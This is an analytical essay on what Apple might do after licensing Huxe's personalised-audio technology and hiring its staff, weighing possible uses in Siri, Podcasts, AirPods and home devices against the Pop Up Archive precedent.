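Apple has not announced any plans for Huxe's people or technology, so every account of its intentions is inference. The public filing gives few clues. According to the Czech translation in Sobotka (2026), *Apple najmul bývalé vývojáře NotebookLM*, it describes Huxe as the developer of a mobile app for personalised audio, and Apple as a company that makes phones, computers and other devices and also offers services, without connecting the two businesses.

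Most of the specific guesses are about Siri or Apple's Podcasts app. Bergmann says Apple's plans are still open but thinks audio should suit voice-controlled assistants such as Siri. Scott suggests that Apple could build something like Huxe into Podcasts, and Chawake's headline also points to AI-generated podcasts. Küstür includes a heading about possible new Podcasts features, but says in the article that any link to Podcasts is unknown. Notarianni (2026), in *Apple ha comprato tecnologie e assunto dipendenti di Huxe*, mentions the iPhone, AirPods and above all Apple's future home products, but notes that nothing confirms this.

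Two other guesses are too vague to test, because almost anything Apple did would fit them. Sobotka thinks the deal probably relates to AI for Apple's own services, and iTouch.hu expects personalised audio to open up new possibilities across Apple's products.

These writers start from what Huxe's app did and look for an Apple product that does something similar.

### Would a briefing suit Siri?

Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple announced in June 2026, runs on Google's Gemini models. When the two companies announced their partnership that January, they said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers.

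Apple had been promising a more personal Siri for two years. In June 2024 it demonstrated an assistant that could find a flight in someone's email and check when it would land, but it postponed the feature in March 2025. Bergmann cites delays like this as one reason people doubt Apple's AI strategy. The software developer Simon Willison noted that even after the June 2026 announcement, developers who installed the test version of iOS 27 had to join a waiting list for Siri AI.

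Huxe's app also found flights in emails and checked their status. The main difference is that an assistant usually waits for a question. Martin complained that people don't know what to ask smart speakers, and a better model doesn't solve that problem by itself. A morning briefing would give people one easy thing to ask for, and each item could prompt a question or an instruction. If Siri mentions that a meeting has moved, for example, the listener could tell it to correct the calendar.

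Apple already offers a basic version of Huxe's briefing. Since 2020, people with a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, have been able to ask Siri "what's my update?" and hear their appointments and reminders, the weather, traffic and news. But the update is a series of short items, and it doesn't pick out what matters from an inbox. None of the reports on the Huxe deal identifies an iOS 27 feature that does everything Huxe's briefing did.

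Apple has also made personalised speech. Workout Buddy, released for the Apple Watch in 2025, uses the wearer's exercise data to generate spoken encouragement in a voice based on those of Apple's fitness trainers. A sentence or two during a run is much easier to write than five minutes of conversation. Huxe's people have worked on these longer conversations for more than a year, so they could be most useful in helping Apple make them.

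Huxe's programmes relied on two hosts, but Siri is supposed to be a single assistant, so Apple would have to decide how many voices to use. It could use one voice and let the listener take the second host's place by interrupting. But most newcomers to Huxe only listened, so a briefing that relied on interruptions might sound flat to new users, the people Apple would most need to win over.

Cost could be a problem too. At the five cents per briefing assumed earlier for Huxe, 100 million daily listeners would cost Apple about $1.8 billion a year. Apple could reduce this a lot by generating the voices on the phone, and it has more control over the hardware than Huxe had.

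Work on Siri seems the most plausible of the published guesses. Huxe's staff are unlikely to have contributed to the version Apple announced in June, though, because Apple notified the Commission of the deal that same month.

### What Apple can see that Huxe couldn't

According to AI Engineer, Huxe's users had to connect their email and calendar accounts. Apple could skip much of that step because it makes the operating system.

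On an iPhone, an app normally can't read another app's data. It can ask for permission to see some data, such as the calendar, but not the messages stored in Apple's Mail app. A company like Huxe therefore has to ask the user to sign in with their email provider, such as Google, and approve access there. Apple's own software already indexes the messages in Mail for search, and Apple can let Siri use that index too.

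Text messages are harder for an outside developer to access. Suppose Nora, the listener in the earlier example, gets a text from her husband saying he has handed in the school's permission form. Huxe's app would still have reminded her about the form at breakfast, because it had access to the school's email but not to her texts. An assistant with access to both could leave out the reminder.

The operating system can also detect when someone has turned off an alarm or put in earphones. Apple could use this to offer the briefing when people are likely to want it, whereas Huxe's listeners had to remember to open the app.

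Many iPhone owners, though, read their mail in Google's Gmail app, and if they have never added the account to Apple Mail, Apple has no copy of the messages. Google has them, and its Daily Brief already uses them. Some people also won't want any company, even one that already stores their private messages, to turn them into a radio programme.

Apple needs little help from Huxe to get personal data. Huxe's knowledge of how to use that data is more useful, such as how to choose five minutes of material from a full inbox and make it pleasant to hear.

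### The dispute over Siri AI in Europe

Siri AI's absence from the EU has led to a dispute involving the DMA, the same law that made the Huxe deal public. A personal briefing that depended on Siri AI would presumably be unavailable there too.

Apple and the EU have argued about this before. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence from the EU because of the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to give other companies' products access to the same phone functions as their own. Apple argued that complying could put users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the decision as a sign that Apple knew the features would hurt competition. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in April 2025, about six months after its American launch.

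Apple kept complaining about the law. In September 2025, it said in a public statement, *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users*, that the DMA was forcing it to make "concerning" changes.

Both sides have a point. If Siri alone could read a person's mail and texts, no startup could offer an equally good Huxe-style briefing on an iPhone, however well it wrote the scripts. Equal access would fix that, but it would also let more companies ask for some of the most private data on the phone. The 2024 case suggests that Apple may be delaying Siri AI in the EU rather than withholding it for good.

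Language is another obstacle in parts of Europe. In *Apple licencoval AI podcasty Huxe od tvůrců NotebookLM*, Vránová (2026) warns Czech readers that features like Huxe's would face a language barrier for now. A conversation between two hosts is harder to adapt to another language than a list of appointments because the jokes and hesitations also have to sound natural.

### Could Apple Podcasts generate its own shows?

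Apple's existing AI features for podcasts mostly help people navigate shows made by others. The Podcasts app transcribes episodes automatically. MacSparky's *Transcripts in Apple Podcasts* notes that listeners can search the transcripts and tap a passage to hear it. Since December 2025, the app has also created chapters for some episodes that came without them.

Generating a show would be a bigger change, because Apple would be responsible for what the hosts said. Apple would also have to decide which sources the hosts could use, how to correct mistakes and whether the show should appear beside ordinary podcasts.

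Podcast makers would have little reason to object to a private briefing about someone's own meetings, because it doesn't replace any existing podcast. But a generated episode on a public subject, such as Victorian architecture, competes with people who make shows about that subject and might draw on their work.

Apple has reasons not to annoy podcasters. It takes a share of the revenue from subscriptions they sell through its app, and it needs their cooperation for new features. Podnews Weekly Review, a podcast about the industry, has described how Apple's new video format is making hosting companies and creators rethink what "open" distribution means. Podcasts have traditionally been files that a hosting company publishes in a feed for any app to read, so a format designed around one company's app is a sensitive matter, and shows made by Apple itself would probably be more sensitive.

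Apple's rules for podcast makers could become embarrassing too. They require creators to include only material they have the right to use, as quoted in *podcast hosts address ai concerns*. Huxe took much of its material from the open web. If Apple did the same, creators would ask whether Apple's own shows met that standard. Amazon avoided some of this trouble by licensing news for its generated podcasts. Apple has at least considered paying publishers, since MacSparky mentions a New York Times report that it was negotiating to license published material for training AI. However, a licence to train a model wouldn't necessarily cover using the material in a programme.

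Accuracy would worry Apple as well. In December 2024 its software summarised a BBC news alert with the false statement that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and the next month Apple suspended AI summaries for news apps. Readers could check that one line of text against the BBC's article, but a mistake in a ten-minute conversation would be harder to catch.

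Labels would help listeners recognize AI-generated audio, but not judge whether its facts are right. Someone who asks for a briefing on their own inbox already knows that a machine made it. But a generated documentary in a list of ordinary podcasts would need a clear label on the screen and probably a spoken one, since people often listen without looking. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated audio in a form that software can detect.

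Apple could use Huxe's skills in Podcasts without generating whole shows. Podnews Weekly Review has looked at AI tools that choose what to play next and let listeners chat with a podcast. Apple already has the transcripts it would need to answer questions about an episode. A synthetic host could also introduce a few real podcasts chosen for the morning commute. That would send listeners to podcast makers instead of competing with them. This seems a more likely first step for Podcasts than the generated shows in Chawake's headline, although no outlet appears to have suggested it.

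### AirPods and the home

Three days before an Apple event on the smart home, Notarianni wrote that Huxe's technology could be ideal for a home hub with a screen, which Apple was expected to present. It fits in some ways, since Huxe's app showed pictures and details as the hosts mentioned them, which a speaker with a screen could also do, and people already used the app while getting ready in the morning. But Apple had notified the Commission of the deal only four months earlier, when it would already have designed most of any product it planned to sell that autumn, so a software update is more realistic than a launch feature.

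A briefing read aloud in the kitchen could reveal a medical appointment or a message about a surprise party to the whole family, a problem Huxe's phone app didn't have. The device would have to recognise who was asking and perhaps who else was there. Notarianni notes that Amazon's Alexa+, which he sees as a rival in this area, can already tell household members apart. HomePods can also do this by voice.

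AirPods avoid most of this because only the wearer hears them. They would also suit the walks and commutes that Huxe's founders had in mind. But they depend on the phone for nearly all the work, so a briefing through AirPods would be another version of the Siri idea.

### What happened after Apple bought Pop Up Archive?

Pop Up Archive, which Apple bought in 2017 and confirmed buying that December, is a useful comparison because its technology also had an obvious place in Apple's Podcasts app. The small Californian company turned recorded speech into searchable text and ran a podcast search engine.

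In June 2019, about eighteen months after the purchase, Apple announced that its Podcasts app would use machine learning to index the words spoken in episodes so that people could search for them. Apple added full transcripts in March 2024, more than six years after the purchase.

Both features are close to what Pop Up Archive did, but nothing public shows that its staff or code produced either one. Speech recognition improved greatly in those years, and Apple had many engineers working on it for Siri. Apple runs one of the world's biggest podcast apps, so it would probably have added search and transcripts anyway.

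A guess in 2017 that Apple wanted searchable podcasts would have looked right by 2019, but the person who made it would not have learned whether the purchase led to the feature. The same could easily happen with Huxe. If Siri gains a spoken briefing in 2027, many articles will probably credit Huxe, although Google and Amazon have given Apple enough reason to build one even without the deal.

On the same timeline, a feature would appear eighteen months after the Huxe notification, in December 2027. It could come sooner, since AI products appear faster now than they did in 2019, but we can infer almost nothing from its absence so far.

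### Reasons to expect little

Vránová, citing AppleInsider, reports that Huxe's LinkedIn page listed five employees, and that none of their profiles showed a move to another company. The profiles are weak evidence of who has moved, but even if everyone joined Apple, it would have gained only five people.

Five people can still make a difference if they work on the right thing. A group about that size built the first version of NotebookLM, but that group was free to decide what to build inside an experimental part of Google. Siri already has hundreds of millions of users, and a new team there would have to fit in with existing plans.

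The non-exclusive licence doesn't limit what Apple itself can do with the technology, so it is a weaker reason for low expectations than it may seem. Because Huxe still owns its technology, AppleInsider goes too far when, according to Vránová, it suggests that the licence wording may be a legal technicality and the deal effectively an acquisition. The non-exclusive terms do suggest that Apple either didn't think it was worth paying to keep the technology from rivals or couldn't get Huxe to agree. A company planning a major product around Huxe's code would probably have wanted more control over it.

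Apple can give its new employees any work it likes. Spielman could design interfaces for almost any app, and Martin's experience leading NotebookLM would be valuable to any team building a consumer AI product. Engineers who know how to get natural dialogue from other companies' models could improve Siri's ordinary answers without anyone outside Apple noticing. That seems at least as likely as a recognisable Huxe feature.

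### What would show which guess is right?

Job titles would probably provide the first evidence of Apple's plans. If two or three former Huxe employees turn up in the same Apple group, that would be much stronger evidence than any resemblance between products. Patent applications naming them as inventors would be stronger still, but applications are usually published eighteen months after filing, so one filed in December 2026 might not appear until June 2028.

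| Possible use | Signs that would support it |
|---|---|
| Siri briefing | Former Huxe staff on the Siri team; a briefing that covers email and picks up where it left off after a question |
| Generated shows in Podcasts | Licences with publishers for AI-made audio; new rules on labelling; talks with podcast makers |
| AI hosts for existing podcasts | Questions and answers based on transcripts; spoken introductions to recommended episodes |
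| Home products | A briefing that changes with the person asking and hides private items when others are present |
| Unrelated work at Apple | Former Huxe staff spread across different teams, with no new audio feature |
| No lasting use | The founders start another company; few or no employees join Apple |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Apple might license news for Siri's written answers, and a two-host programme could just be a copy of NotebookLM, which many companies have already imitated. A programme that resumes smoothly after an interruption would be a slightly stronger sign, because Huxe's team worked on that problem and few products handle it well.

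Apple usually presents its main software plans at its developer conference in June. Huxe's people could have been at Apple for a full year by the 2027 conference, so that will be the earliest good test of the guess about Siri.
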